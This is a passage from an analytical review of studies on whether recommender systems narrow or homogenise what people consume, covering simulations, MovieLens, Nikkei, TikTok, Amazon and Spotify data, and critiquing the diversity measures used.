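This shopper is as adventurous in the last month as in the first, and their effective number of categories has grown almost fivefold. Their Gini still rises because coffee increasingly outweighs each of the other categories, and this could be mistaken for a loss of diversity. When histories accumulate, the set of things a person has consumed can't shrink, so a rising Gini would not show that it had narrowed.

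In this example, the Gini rises quickly and then levels off, as it did on Last.fm. On Amazon it rose in almost a straight line, so accumulation may not fully explain the rise there. The researchers could test this by calculating the Gini separately for each month, using the same number of choices per user. They could also keep every user's choice probabilities fixed from the start and measure how much the Gini still rises. An appendix tracks how much of the catalogue individual users cover, but only at adoption rates of 0.2 and 0.8. Without figures for zero adoption, these results can't isolate the recommender's effect.

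### Even consumption from a short list

The opposite finding, that recommendations diversify what individuals consume, also depends on the Gini. In the 2025 paper, for example, one algorithm, LightGCN, recommended only the 20 most popular of 1,561 categories, so at full adoption every simulated purchase came from those 20. The average individual Gini was still about 11% lower than at zero adoption, and Barlacchi and colleagues counted this as an increase in diversity.

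The newer paper is more careful about a similar case. On Last.fm, SpectralCF also lowered the individual Gini, but hardly any artists gained new listeners. Barlacchi and colleagues conclude that users were dividing their attention differently among artists they already played, rather than exploring.

Even with a reliable measure of breadth, we could learn little about preferences from this simulation, because its users have no tastes that exposure could change. They have only histories that affect which items they consider. The simulation can therefore test whether recommendations affect what users consume, but not whether people come to want different things as a result.

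### Growing alike without growing narrower

The evidence that recommenders can make people's consumption more alike is stronger. On Amazon, the average overlap between users' histories more than doubled under the three algorithms that concentrated demand most, as adoption went from zero to full. On Last.fm, the largest increase was about 15%.

Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, found that repeated retraining can cause this. They simulated 100 users with fixed preferences, who chose items based on how much they expected to like them and how high they were listed. An item in tenth place had to seem about six times as good as the one in first place to be chosen. The baseline was an ideal recommender that knew exactly how much each user would enjoy every item. By this standard, some overlap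 is desirable because people with similar tastes should often choose the same things.

When Chaney and colleagues trained the recommenders only once, similar users' choices overlapped slightly more than under the ideal recommender, but the difference soon faded. When they retrained the recommenders after every round, the excess overlap kept growing, without a matching gain in how much users enjoyed their choices. Users who fared worse generally also had more excess overlap with the user most similar to them.

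Chaney and colleagues measured how much users' choices overlapped, not how broad any one user's choices were, although they describe this result as users consuming "a more narrow range of items". Each user consumes exactly one new item per round, so everyone ends up with the same number of different items under every algorithm.

*Filter Bubble or Homogenization?* measures the two separately. It simulates 1,000 users who each consume one item per round for 100 rounds. Every item has a quality and a position on a line of genres, and every user has a fixed favourite position. The value of an item to a user is

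quality − distance between the item's genre and the user's favourite

Users have only rough estimates of both, so they also learn from recommendations. Some recommenders show them how often other people, or people similar to them, have consumed an item. Compared with no recommendations, these recommenders made users' average choices much more alike but hardly changed how varied the typical user's choices were.

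This average hides two opposite effects. Users with unusual tastes consumed a wider range of genres because the recommender drew them towards popular items in the middle. Users with mainstream tastes consumed a narrower range because those items were already close to their favourites.

When the recommender showed how popular an item was within its genre, individual users also chose a wider range of items than they did without recommendations, but they still became more like one another.

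Accurate information about genre had the opposite effect. Users who knew what kind of item they were getting stayed close to their favourites, so their consumption became narrower and differed more from other people's. This happened because they had become better at finding what they already liked, not because their tastes had become simpler.

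## Records of real users on MovieLens, a news service, TikTok and Amazon

In Barlacchi and colleagues' simulation, people spread their choices less evenly over time even when they ignored every recommendation. Records of real users show a similar change, and it is again unclear how much of it the recommender caused.

These records come from observational studies, in which researchers track what people do without controlling who gets which recommendations. Pappalardo, Ferragina and colleagues (2024), in *A survey on the impact of AI-based recommenders on human behaviours*, reviewed 144 articles and concluded that such studies struggle to establish causes. Everyone usually uses the same system, so there is no comparison group without it. If consumption narrows, the recommender may be responsible, but tastes may also have settled with age and experience, the platform may have changed its catalogue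 or layout, or people with broad tastes may have left, much as unpredictable users did in Krueger and colleagues' simulation.

### Film ratings on MovieLens

MovieLens is a free website where people rate films and get recommendations for more. GroupLens, a research group at the University of Minnesota, runs it without a commercial motive, so it has less reason than most platforms to want predictable users. Nguyen, Hui and colleagues analysed MovieLens records in *Exploring the filter bubble* (2014). As far as they knew, they were the first to measure how a recommender affects the variety of content individuals see.

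They compared films using the "tag genome", a table that scores how relevant each of about 1,100 tags, such as "futuristic" or "humorous", is to each film. The scores run from 0 to 1. The distance between two films i and j is

d = √ Σ (relevance of tag to i − relevance of tag to j)²

where the sum runs over all the tags. With only three tags, a film that scores 0.9, 0.1 and 0.5 is 0.86 away from one that scores 0.2, 0.6 and 0.5. A set of films is diverse if its members are far apart on average.

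GroupLens described the rest of the method in a blog post. The researchers discarded each user's first 15 ratings, because MovieLens had picked those films to learn about a new user's tastes. They also discarded the next three months of ratings, partly because new users often rate films they saw before joining. They divided the remaining ratings into blocks of ten consecutive ratings. Because every block is the same size, a longer history doesn't by itself change the measure, as it may have changed the Gini coefficients in the simulation. But the blocks cover different lengths of time, since one user might rate ten films in an evening and another might take a year.

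The researchers placed users who had taken MovieLens recommendations in at least half of their blocks in a "following" group, and users who had never taken them in an "ignoring" group. The researchers then compared the diversity of each group's films at the beginning and end of its members' histories.

The films that users watched became more alike over time, but less so for users who followed MovieLens's recommendations than for those who ignored them. The films that MovieLens recommended also became slightly more alike. Followers gave higher ratings to what they watched, and Nguyen's doctoral thesis, *Enhancing User Experience With Recommender Systems Beyond Prediction Accuracies* (2016), adds that they received more diverse recommendations than users who ignored the system.

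This result surprised the researchers, who had set out to test the concern that recommenders trap people among ever more similar content. They concluded that people's consumption naturally narrows as their tastes develop, and that following recommendations can slow this narrowing.

### Would the followers have narrowed less anyway?

The study's main advantage over a simple before-and-after comparison is that it has a second group. An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose both groups start with a diversity score of 100, and the followers end at 94 and the ignorers at 90. Looking only at the followers, we would say that the recommender cost them 6 points. Using the ignorers as the baseline gives

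effect = (94 − 100) − (90 − 100) = +4

so the recommender now appears to have preserved 4 points of diversity. But this is correct only if the followers, left to themselves, would also have fallen to 90.

MovieLens users chose for themselves whether to follow recommendations, which is good reason to doubt that following them kept people's viewing broader. Someone who loves slasher films and knows the genre well has little use for suggestions and will probably keep watching slasher films. Someone curious about unfamiliar films will take more suggestions and also keep watching a broader range. This explanation fits the followers' more diverse recommendations, since MovieLens bases its suggestions on people's own ratings. It also fits their higher ratings, because people whom the system serves badly presumably stop taking its advice.

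Rystrøm (2023) points out in *An Offer you Cannot Refuse?* that the study also leaves out everyone between the two groups. The pattern would be more convincing if users who followed recommendations in a fifth of their blocks narrowed by an intermediate amount. Self-selection could still explain it, because users' curiosity also varies by degree. Researchers can rule out self-selection by assigning recommendations at random, as a later field experiment on MovieLens did.

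The ignoring group is also an imperfect baseline because its members still used a website that a recommender had arranged, and they could get suggestions from Netflix, reviewers and friends. *Interactive Content Diversity and User Exploration in Online Movie Recommenders* (2023) cites the study as evidence that people's consumption narrows "even without recommendations". This somewhat overstates the data, which show narrowing among people who didn't act on one website's recommendations.

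Some narrowing probably happens without any recommender. People who join a film site may start by rating the varied famous films that almost everyone has seen, and later have only the kind they seek out left to rate. They also learn what they enjoy, and if that is why their choices narrow, their preferences may not have changed. Aridor and colleagues, who built their simulation to explain the MovieLens result, argue that researchers should collect data on what users believe about items and how those beliefs change.

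Users leaving can't explain the fall within each group, because the researchers compared the same people's early and late ratings. But the comparison excludes anyone who left within a few months, so the result applies only to people who kept rating films. The followers and ignorers may also have stayed for different lengths of time, which would give one group more time to narrow.

A later thesis on MovieLens, *Are We Watching More Diverse Movies in the Digital Age?* (2021), used a different measure of how dissimilar films are and also found declining diversity, both for individuals and for users as a whole. This makes the downward trend more credible but doesn't help identify the cause.

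### A simulation of the same website

Noordeh, Levin and colleagues (2020), in *Echo Chambers in Collaborative Filtering Based Recommendation Systems*, reached a much gloomier conclusion from MovieLens data. They trained a recommender based on matrix factorisation on 94,157 real ratings by 1,000 users. In each round it recommended 100 new films to every simulated user, added the users' ratings of those films to the data and retrained. They measured diversity with the same tag-based distance as Nguyen and colleagues, averaged over all pairs of films. (By this distance, the two most similar films in the dataset are *Saw V* and *Saw VI*.)

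The average distance fell by about 7%, from 6.75 before users entered the system to 6.30 by the tenth round. By then each user had watched 1,000 recommended films, which would take almost three years at one film every evening. Noordeh and colleagues call the recommender's effect profound and describe the decrease as "7σ", but σ here measures how precisely they know the average. Simulating a hundred times as many users would make σ ten times smaller even if the decrease stayed the same.

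The two figures also measure the diversity of different sets of films. The starting value covers films that real people had rated, while the later one covers films that the algorithm recommended. Some of the gap could therefore exist from the first round, before any feedback loop has had time to operate.

The difference from the MovieLens study comes mainly from how the simulated users behave. They watch everything the system recommends and give each film exactly the rating it predicted. A real user who is tired of war films can skip the next one or give it two stars, and the system will learn from this. The simulated users never correct the system, so retraining only reinforces its own predictions. The simulation is a reasonable way to find out what an algorithm does without such corrections, but it can't show how much real users' choices would narrow. It also has no group without recommendations,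 so it couldn't have detected the narrowing that Nguyen and colleagues found among people who ignored recommendations.

Noordeh and colleagues then tested whether a single user could escape narrow recommendations by changing only their own ratings. They tried several optimisation methods and simpler strategies, such as giving high ratings to films as far as possible from the user's history. None significantly increased the diversity of the recommendations, and they concluded that escape was infeasible. It is safer to say that they didn't find a way, because they describe the search problem as difficult and their methods may have missed a solution. Real users also have the easier option of searching for something else.

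### New subscribers to a Japanese news service

The narrowing on MovieLens took place over long rating histories, but Sonoda, Toriumi and colleagues (2018), in *Analysis and Modeling of Behavioral Changes in a News Service*, found narrowing in little more than a month. They studied 1,037 users of the online service of Nikkei, one of Japan's largest newspaper companies, who had joined in May 2017 and read between 10 and 100 articles. They compared what these people read on 1–10 June with what they read on 6–15 July.

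The researchers sorted articles into topics by who read them, ignoring the text. They linked two articles if at least 62% of the less-read article's readers had also read the other. If 200 people read one article and 1,000 read another, for example, the two were linked only if at least 124 people had read both. An algorithm then divided the resulting network into clusters of closely linked articles, and the researchers calculated the entropy of each person's reading across these clusters.

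Average entropy fell from 0.718 to 0.619. If the researchers used natural logarithms, the effective number of topics fell from about 2.05 to 1.86, or by 9%. The fall was statistically significant, but topics became more varied for 355 of the 1,037 readers.

Part of the decrease could be an artefact of small samples. About 70,000 articles had enough readers to analyse, but only 17,233 had strong enough links to enter the network, so someone who read ten articles in a period may have had just a few that counted. Small samples understate entropy, so it will appear to fall if people have fewer counted articles in July than in June. For a reader who likes two topics equally, the expected estimate is 0.54 with four articles and 0.48 with three. That difference is more than half of the reported decrease, even though the reader's tastes are the same. Sonoda and colleagues avoided the last part of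 their data, where the clusters contained fewer articles, but the comparison would be more reliable if they had used the same number of articles from each reader in both periods.

People's tastes hardly change with age in five weeks, so other explanations seem more plausible. These people had just subscribed, and new subscribers probably look around before settling on the sections they want. The news was also different in July. News about a famous player of shogi, a Japanese board game similar to chess, attracted 14% of the readers who narrowed most and 7% of those who broadened, while politics attracted 27% and 39%. People whose interests depend on current events may look narrower or broader from one month to the next because the news has changed.

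The readers whose reading narrowed most were also older, on average, and more often men. Sonoda and colleagues link the age difference to research suggesting that people become less mentally flexible as they age. But older readers may instead have joined the service for a particular purpose, such as following one industry.

It isn't clear how far a recommender was involved. The researchers say the changes happened before recommendations were developed, but they also suspect that ranking systems contributed. If Nikkei was not yet personalising its articles, this study would give better evidence than the MovieLens study does that reading can narrow without a personalised recommender. The study had no comparison group, so its data can't show whether the site's layout made any difference.

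Sonoda and colleagues therefore turned to a simulation, in which diversity usually fell, but fell less with collaborative filtering (recommending what similar users read) than with no recommendations. This agrees with the MovieLens result, but the narrowing comes partly from the simulation's assumptions. Reading about a category raises a simulated reader's interest in it by 1 + r times the usual amount if the category already interests them more than average, and by 1 − r times if it doesn't. Strong interests therefore tend to grow faster than weak ones, whatever the recommender does. This makes the simulation better evidence about which recommender slows the narrowing than about whether real readers' interests narrow.

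### Changing topics on TikTok

TikTok's main feed plays one recommended video after another, so users choose much less for themselves than on MovieLens. That makes it a natural place to check whether personalised feeds steadily narrow what people watch. In *Counting How the Seconds Count*, Masood, Kannan and colleagues (2026) collected viewing histories that 100 users had downloaded from TikTok. They cut the histories to 160 days to make them comparable, which left an average of about 36,000 videos per user.

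A model that processes both images and sound turned each video into a list of numbers, and the researchers grouped similar videos into 100 clusters. One cluster contained people talking to the camera while cooking, and another contained pets. To check the clusters, the researchers showed 22 people two pairs of videos at a time, one pair from the same cluster and one from different clusters, and asked which pair was more alike. People chose the pair from the same cluster 85% of the time, compared with 50% expected from guessing.

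On a typical day, TikTok recommended videos from about 52 clusters, but users spent around half of their viewing time on five of them. This share showed no clear trend over the 160 days. About four of the five clusters changed from one day to the next. Over the whole period, the median user's top five clusters took up 21% of their viewing time, and their top 20 took up 52%. Masood and colleagues conclude that people can be in a narrow "micro-bubble" on any given day while seeing a wide variety of videos over several months.

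Some of the daily turnover is probably chance. Users watched about 330 videos a day on average. If someone watched that many videos of equal length, drawn at random from 100 equally common clusters, the day's top five would take up about 12% of the time, not 5%, because some clusters would get more videos than others by chance. The next day's top five would be almost entirely different, although nothing about the person or the feed had changed. This kind of chance variation can't explain why the top five took up half of the day's viewing, so the daily concentration looks real, but high turnover is weak evidence that people's interests are changing.

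The flat trend is more relevant to the claim that recommenders simplify tastes, but it has limits too. Masood and colleagues report slopes smaller than 0.0004. If that is the change in share per day, the top five's share could still have risen or fallen by as much as 6 percentage points over 160 days. The participants were also regular users, and many had probably been on TikTok for years. If TikTok narrows people's viewing in their first weeks, those users' records would start too late to show it. The data also exclude people who left TikTok because the feed bored them.

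Without a comparison group, a flat line also doesn't rule out an effect from the recommender. It could have kept these people's viewing from becoming more varied, for instance as they discovered new subjects. Or it could have added variety to viewing that would otherwise have narrowed, as GroupLens believes MovieLens did.

The study also offers weak evidence that people want more variety than their habits suggest. In a separate part, participants watched their own TikTok feed for ten minutes and rated the quality of the videos. They tended to give higher ratings when the session was less like their viewing history. The association was small, and a session might have differed from someone's history because TikTok had found unusually good videos. But the result fits the models in which people tire of what they keep seeing.

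Masood and colleagues also report that feeds became more individual, based on the finding that the videos people watched had fewer likes over time. If so, TikTok users would be growing less alike, unlike the simulated Amazon shoppers. But newer videos have had less time to collect likes, so unless the researchers allowed for this, the average number of likes would fall towards the end of every user's history, even if the feed treated everyone the same throughout.

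### The "barrier to exit" on Amazon

A person with varied tastes could still find it hard to change them on a platform that keeps recommending things that match their old ones. In *Human self-determination within algorithmic sociotechnical systems* (2019), Rakova and Chowdhury proposed measuring this difficulty as the "barrier to exit", the effort a user has to make before the system registers that their preference has changed. They demonstrated the measure on MovieLens, and Rystrøm applied it to Amazon book ratings from 1998 to 2018.

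The calculation starts by giving each person a score for each category of book in each period:

score = Σ (how well the book fits the category × the rating it received)

A pure thriller with five stars adds 5 to a reader's thriller score, and a four-star crime novel that is half a thriller adds 2. Rystrøm then calculates a normal range for the score, from two standard deviations below its recent average to two above. A reader counts as having changed preference when their score goes above this range and later drops below it. The barrier to exit is the sum of the scores in between. If a reader's thriller scores go from above the range to 6, then 5, then 4, and then fall below the range, the barrier is 15. If they fall below it straight after the 6, the barrier is 6.

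Rystrøm found that the barrier grew by 1.8% a year, or 43% over twenty years, after allowing for how many ratings people made. The theory behind the test, which resembles Russell's argument, is that companies profit from predictable customers and so have a reason to make preferences harder to change. Rystrøm takes the growth as evidence that Amazon's recommender made preferences harder to change, but adds that it isn't a "smoking gun".

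The formula doesn't include recommendations. Someone who slowly loses interest in thrillers will have a high barrier even if they buy all their books in a shop with no recommender and rate them on Amazon afterwards. The formula also counts bad ratings as interest, because a one-star thriller still adds 1 to the score. A reader who gives ten thrillers one star each scores as highly as one who gives two thrillers five stars. It is therefore hard to infer from a rising barrier how people's preferences changed, let alone whether the software changed them. Rystrøm acknowledges that ratings are only a small part of what Amazon uses, and that browsing and purchases probably matter more.

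The sample is also very selective. The original dataset contains 51 million ratings by about 15 million users, but the analysis covers just over 50,000 of those users, or about one in 300. Most people didn't rate enough books, and others never changed preference by this definition. The analysis can't measure a barrier for the people who were most stuck, whose interest never fell, perhaps because Amazon kept recommending more of the same. It also can't measure one for those who found it easiest to leave, who switched so abruptly that they gave no ratings in between.

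The data also can't show that the rise over twenty years came from individual readers gradually becoming more set in their ways. There are 84,806 measured barriers, fewer than two per person on average, so the trend mostly compares different people who used Amazon at different times. There were few observations in the early years, when Amazon was much smaller. Readers who rated books publicly in 2000 may have changed their minds more or less often than those who did so in 2015, and the statistical model can only partly adjust for this. Amazon's catalogue and people's reviewing habits may also have changed.

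Rystrøm suggests auditing such systems with "sock puppets", fake accounts that researchers control. Researchers could, for example, give a hundred accounts the same history of thrillers, switch them all to gardening books on the same day, and count the purchases each one makes before most of its recommendations are about gardening. Repeating the test every year would show whether the system was becoming slower to respond to a change of taste. Differences between readers wouldn't affect the results, but the test couldn't show how real readers respond to the delay.

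## Spotify's podcast experiment

In spring 2019, Spotify randomly varied the podcasts it suggested to 852,937 paying subscribers, and Holtz and colleagues analysed what these people then streamed. Random assignment removes the self-selection that makes the MovieLens records hard to interpret. The researchers could also see what people played from parts of the app that the experiment did not change, which is some evidence of what people wanted, not just what they were shown.

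### Ten suggestions

The experiment ran from 18 April to 2 May in seventeen countries. It covered people who had never streamed or followed a podcast on Spotify and who opened the app's Home page in that time. They all saw a row of ten suggestions called "Podcasts to Try" near the top of the page. For 405,401 of them, a neural network picked podcasts they seemed likely to follow, based on their demographic details and the music they had played. The other 447,536 saw the ten podcasts most popular with users of their own gender, age group and country. Each person's suggestions stayed the same throughout the experiment, and Spotify hid the row once that person had streamed or followed any podcast.

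Both groups therefore received recommendations, and "less diverse" means less diverse than in the group that saw a list of popular shows. The experiment also can't show that anyone's podcast listening became narrower than it used to be, because nobody in it had listened to podcasts on Spotify before.

### More listening, less variety per listener

The table gives the effect of personalised suggestions compared with popular ones. "Elsewhere" covers the rest of the app, such as the search page and the user's own library.

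| | All streams | Started from Home | Started elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Podcast streams per user | +28.90% | +55.75% | +10.47% |
| People who streamed at least once | +36.33% | +59.17% | +12.55% |
| Average entropy among those people | −11.51% | −17.70% | −3.31% |
| Differences between listeners | +5.96% | +14.04% | no clear change |

Entropy across Spotify's thirteen podcast categories averaged about 0.62 among listeners who had seen popular shows and 0.55 among those who had seen personalised ones. These figures correspond to about 1.86 and 1.73 effective categories. The last row shows how far each listener's mix of categories was from their group's average. Personalisation made each person's listening less varied and increased the differences between listeners.

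Lee and Hosanagar found nearly the reverse. Their experiment, with 1.1 million users of a large North American retailer, compared "people who bought this also bought" recommendations with no recommendations. Individual shoppers' choices stayed as diverse or became more so, while total sales became more concentrated. Recommendations led people to explore new kinds of product, but similar people explored the same ones. Niche products sold more but lost market share because popular products gained even more.

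Holtz and colleagues suggest that the two experiments may disagree partly because one measured diversity by category and the other by product. This can't be the whole explanation, because they also found that personalised suggestions spread streams more evenly over the 1,000 most popular podcasts (a Gini coefficient of 0.642, against 0.692 without personalisation). So even by a product-level measure, collective diversity rose on Spotify and fell at the retailer.

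The different baselines seem a better explanation. In Spotify's comparison group, everyone of the same gender, age group and country saw the same ten popular shows. Replacing those lists with personal ones was almost bound to spread listening over more shows and make people's choices differ more. The retailer's comparison group saw no such list, so the recommender there introduced a shared push towards popular products where there had been none.

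### Is the fall in entropy real?

The 11.51% figure compares only people who streamed something, and the suggestions affected who did. Including everyone would be worse, because non-listeners count as having zero entropy. By that measure, personalisation raised average entropy by 21%, simply because more people listened.

But leaving out non-listeners introduces a different error. About 27% of the listeners in the personalised group were presumably people who would not have tried a podcast if they had seen the popular list. If the other 73% kept an average entropy of 0.62 and these newcomers averaged 0.35, the group's average would fall to 0.55, even though personalisation had not narrowed anyone's listening.

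Holtz and colleagues therefore used a method called principal stratification to estimate the effect on people who would have streamed a podcast whichever list they saw. These people can't be identified directly, so the researchers estimated each listener's probability of being one of them from age, gender and account age, then weighted listeners by that probability. They estimated that personalised suggestions lowered entropy by 0.070 in this group, almost exactly the same as the unadjusted difference.

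That agreement is less reassuring than it looks, because the method was always likely to give an estimate close to the unadjusted one. It assumes that, among people with the same age, gender and account age, those who would have listened anyway have the same expected entropy as the newcomers. But these characteristics barely predict who streams podcasts. Even together with the list people saw, they explain only about 0.4% of the variation, so the method could hardly separate the two kinds of listener. The method also assumes that nobody who would have tried a show from the popular list was put off by the personalised one, which is doubtful for people who only wanted to hear the podcast everyone was talking about.

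By the same method, people who would have listened anyway also streamed 0.082 fewer podcasts each when their suggestions were personalised. With so few streams per person, that alone can lower entropy. In the extreme case, each missing stream would have been the second of a listener's two, in a different category from the first, and losing it would cut that listener's entropy from 0.69 to zero. Average entropy would then fall by 0.082 × 0.69, or about 0.057, which is most of the 0.070 fall. The true contribution is probably much smaller, since many of the missing streams would have been further episodes of the same show.

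The category tags are a bigger worry, because even a single show has an entropy of 0.69 if it has two tags, and the newcomers in this experiment averaged only about 1.5 streams over the two weeks. If one listener in ten had played only a show with one tag instead of only a show with two, average entropy would have fallen by 0.07, which is as large as the whole effect.

The figures for podcasts that people followed suggest that tags contribute a lot to the measured diversity. In the comparison group, people who followed any podcast followed about 1.5 on average. If every podcast had a single tag, their average entropy could not have been much above 0.4, because about half of them would have followed one show and scored zero. The actual average was 0.65, so at least a third of the measured diversity must have come from shows with several tags, not from people following several kinds of show.

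Holtz and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell how much of the difference comes from shows with fewer tags. They argue that, for a given number of streams, someone who hears shows with fewer tags is consuming less diverse content. This is plausible, since a show tagged both comedy and true crime may well be more varied than one tagged only true crime. But podcasters choose their own tags, and the makers of popular shows may use more of them. They also plot entropy separately for people who streamed the same number of podcasts, but this doesn't remove the effect of the tags. Counting only one tag per show would have made the result easier to interpret.

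### Streams from the rest of the app

The most interesting result in the table is the 3.31% fall in entropy for streams that started away from the Home page. The search page and the rest of the catalogue were the same for both groups. If people had only been picking from whichever row they were shown, their listening elsewhere should not have differed, so the fall suggests that the recommendations changed what they wanted. Holtz and colleagues conclude that personalised recommendations "have the potential to affect users' preferences".

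The logic is good, but a test for a preference shift also requires that people have the same information. In this experiment, one group had just learned about ten popular podcasts, and the other about ten that suited their taste in music.

The design made this problem worse. Because Spotify hid the row after the first stream, anyone who enjoyed a suggested show had to look for the next episode somewhere else. The app's library keeps the podcasts people follow and the episodes they have downloaded, according to a later version of the paper by Holtz and colleagues. Suppose someone finds a true-crime podcast in the row, follows it, and plays three more episodes from their library. Those three streams count as away from Home, and their entropy is zero because they are all in one category. The listener has found a show they like, much as Freitas-Groff's YouTube viewer found a channel, but may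 still want exactly what they wanted before.

Personalisation also raised the number of people who streamed from elsewhere in the app by 12.55%, and these newcomers could explain the fall in entropy. The fall was small, from about 0.55 to 0.53, or from 1.74 effective categories to 1.71. If everyone else's listening had stayed the same, newcomers with an average entropy of about 0.39 would have been enough to cause it. People who came back for a single show could easily have an average that low. Holtz and colleagues give their adjusted estimate only for all streams together, so it can't be used to check this explanation.

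The last row of the table also gives some reason to doubt that tastes had changed. On the Home page, personalised suggestions made people's category mixes differ more. If the suggestions had moved people's tastes in different directions, we would expect their mixes to differ more in the rest of the app too. The measure of difference there was 0.772 with personalised suggestions and 0.769 with popular ones, a gap within the margin of error.

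Researchers could test for a change in taste by excluding every show a listener first saw in the row and looking only at new shows found through search. Lower entropy among those shows would be harder to explain by people returning to something they already knew. Even this wouldn't be conclusive, because one true-crime podcast often advertises another.

### A similar spillover on a news site

*The Editor vs. the Algorithm* (Claussen, Peukert and Sen, 2019) reports an experiment on a German news site with over 20 million visitors a month. It found another spillover, and a lasting change of taste is an unlikely cause given the experiment's design. An editor normally arranges the site's homepage in the same order for everyone. From December 2017 to May 2018, on a random half of visits, an algorithm filled the fourth position with an article the editor had placed lower down. It predicted which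 kind of article the reader was most likely to click, using that reader's past clicks and what other people were reading at the time.

Claussen and colleagues measured how concentrated each reader's clicks were with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the squared shares of each topic. The index is the reciprocal of the effective number 1/Σp², so a higher value means more concentrated reading. Personalisation raised it by about 5% for clicks on the fourth position and by about 0.5% for clicks on the other positions, whose articles the algorithm didn't choose. All the positions were on the same homepage, so this spillover reaches less far than one into a different part of an app.

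The site assigned each visit separately, so a reader might see the personalised version in the morning and the editor's version in the afternoon. Claussen and colleagues compared the same person's clicks in the two versions. If the algorithm had gradually made someone want only politics, that person would have clicked on more politics in both versions, and most of the effect would have cancelled out in the comparison.

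The spillover must therefore come mainly from something that happens within a visit. Perhaps reading one article about the coalition talks makes people curious about the next, or moving one article up the page changes which others they notice. This is a reason to be careful with the Spotify result, because the choices people make outside a recommender's suggestions can become narrower without any lasting change in what they want.

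In a later version, *The Editor and the Algorithm*, Claussen, Peukert and Sen (2021) add that personalisation narrowed the range of topics people clicked on in the fourth position more for frequent visitors. They describe this as the algorithm driving people into a "rabbit hole" by reinforcing their preferences over time. A simpler explanation is that the algorithm had more data on frequent visitors. For occasional visitors, it relied mostly on what everyone else was reading and had little effect on their range of topics. As it collected more of someone's clicks, it could choose articles closer to their existing interests. The comparison is also between frequent and occasional visitors, who may differ in other ways.

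Random assignment by visit is a good way to measure how a recommender affects people's clicks, but it hides slow changes in the people themselves. An experiment to detect those changes would keep each reader in one version for months and then show everyone the same page.

### After the experiment

Spotify kept each person in one group, so Holtz and colleagues could check whether the differences lasted. In an appendix, they follow both groups from 3 May to 17 July 2019 in periods of about two weeks. The effects on the number of streams, on entropy and on differences between listeners all shrank quickly, and some disappeared. The same happened to the effects on streams that started away from the Home page. Holtz and colleagues conclude that brief exposure to personalised suggestions did not change what people sought out in the long run.

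This is more consistent with people having discovered particular shows than with a lasting change in their taste. In the introduction to the later version, Holtz and colleagues write that people on average went back to the listening habits they would otherwise have had. They add that a company could therefore "course correct" if its recommendations were having an unwanted effect.

Only the first few weeks of the eleven-week follow-up give a clean comparison. Spotify removed the row after the experiment, so at first neither group had it. In late May, Spotify relaunched the personalised version for all its users, in a less prominent position, and from then on the comparison group also received personalised suggestions. If these suggestions change tastes, the relaunch would have changed the comparison group's tastes too, and the difference between the groups would have shrunk even if the original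 effect had lasted.

The exposure was also very small, since people saw ten suggestions for up to two weeks and the row of suggestions disappeared as soon as they took one up. Most rules in mathematical models of changing tastes would predict a very small shift from so little exposure. The experiment is good evidence that a brief encounter with a recommender doesn't have a lasting effect, but Russell's concern is about hundreds of nudges a day over a long time. Holtz and colleagues acknowledge that long-term exposure may have different effects.

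### A year of music on Spotify

The longest record of listening on Spotify comes from an observational study. Anderson, Maystre and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic Effects on the Diversity of Consumption on Spotify*, used data on over 100 million people's music listening. They represented each song as a list of 40 numbers, so that songs which often appear together in playlists have similar numbers. They then scored each listener by how close their songs were, on average, to the centre of everything they had played:

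score = average of cos(angle between a song and the listener's average song)

A lower score means broader listening. Someone who plays only one song scores 1, while someone who divides their time equally between two songs whose vectors are at right angles scores 0.71. Unlike entropy, this measure accounts for how similar the songs are.

Anderson and colleagues scored the diversity of each person's listening twice, once for music they had chosen themselves and once for music from sources such as personalised playlists and automatic radio stations. For the great majority, the music they chose themselves was more diverse. A radio station built around one song is supposed to play similar songs, and people may turn to it when they want that, then explore on their own at other times. The difference therefore doesn't mean that the algorithms had narrowed anyone's taste.

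The researchers tracked people over time by ranking each listener's diversity against that of equally active listeners. Ranks in July 2018 had a correlation of 0.72 with ranks a month later and 0.56 with ranks a year later. Anderson and colleagues interpret this as evidence that diversity is a stable trait. The correlations show that broad listeners tend to remain broader than others, but they can't show whether listeners as a whole are changing, because the ranks would stay the same if everyone's listening narrowed by the same amount.

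People who moved up the ranking came to rely more on their own playlists and less on algorithmic ones. That might mean algorithms hold people back, or that people who become curious about new music start looking for it themselves. Anderson and colleagues say they can't tell whether algorithms cause the difference.

They also ran an experiment that bears on whether Spotify would gain from simpler tastes. For one week, they randomly assigned 540,000 users of the free service to one of three ways of ranking songs in playlists of hits from particular decades: by popularity, by similarity to the user's past listening, or by a model trained to predict which songs people would finish. Compared with ranking by popularity, ranking by similarity increased the number of songs streamed by 26% among people with narrow tastes, but by only 10% among people with broad ones. The larger increase for narrow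 listeners supports one premise of Russell's argument, at least for a simple recommender like this one. Carroll and colleagues' simulation assumed the difference between easy and hard users.

Over a longer period, Spotify may instead have an incentive to encourage broad tastes, as Pinterest may. Among equally active subscribers, those with broad tastes were up to 25 percentage points less likely to have left Spotify a year later. This too is only a correlation, and keen music fans may both listen more broadly and keep paying.

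## Experiments on MovieLens and Netflix explained without changing tastes

The effects of Spotify's podcast suggestions faded within weeks, as we would expect if people had discovered a few shows without acquiring new tastes. Economists who study recommenders often assume that people's tastes stay fixed, but that people have never heard of most of the catalogue, aren't sure how good the rest is, and find searching tedious. In their models, a recommender changes people's choices by changing what they know about and can easily find.

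This explanation is the strongest alternative to the idea that recommenders simplify preferences, because it can explain both why consumption narrows and why it broadens.

### How viewing can narrow while tastes stay fixed

*The Economics of Recommender Systems* (Aridor, Kluver and colleagues, 2022) sets out a version of this explanation for films. In this version, how much a person would enjoy each film is fixed, but they find out only by watching it. Until then, they have an expected rating and some uncertainty around it. They expect similar films to be about equally good, so watching one teaches them about others like it.

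Suppose someone expects to give any unseen film 3 stars, with a standard deviation of 1. They believe that their ratings of two heist films have a correlation of 0.8, and that their ratings of a heist film and a musical have a correlation of 0.1. If they watch a heist film and give it r stars, their beliefs about another film become

expected rating = 3 + correlation × (r − 3)

standard deviation = √(1 − correlation²)

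After giving a heist film four stars, a viewer expects to give the next heist film 3.8, with a standard deviation of 0.6. They expect to give a musical only 3.1 and are almost as unsure about it as before. Even if the first film had earned just the 3 stars they expected, another heist film would now be the safer choice. A viewer who dislikes uncertainty will pick it, learn more about heist films, and become even less likely to try a musical. Their viewing narrows, although they would enjoy a musical just as much as before.

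The researchers' field experiment on MovieLens collected data on beliefs like these, which two of them had earlier called for.

### The MovieLens field experiment

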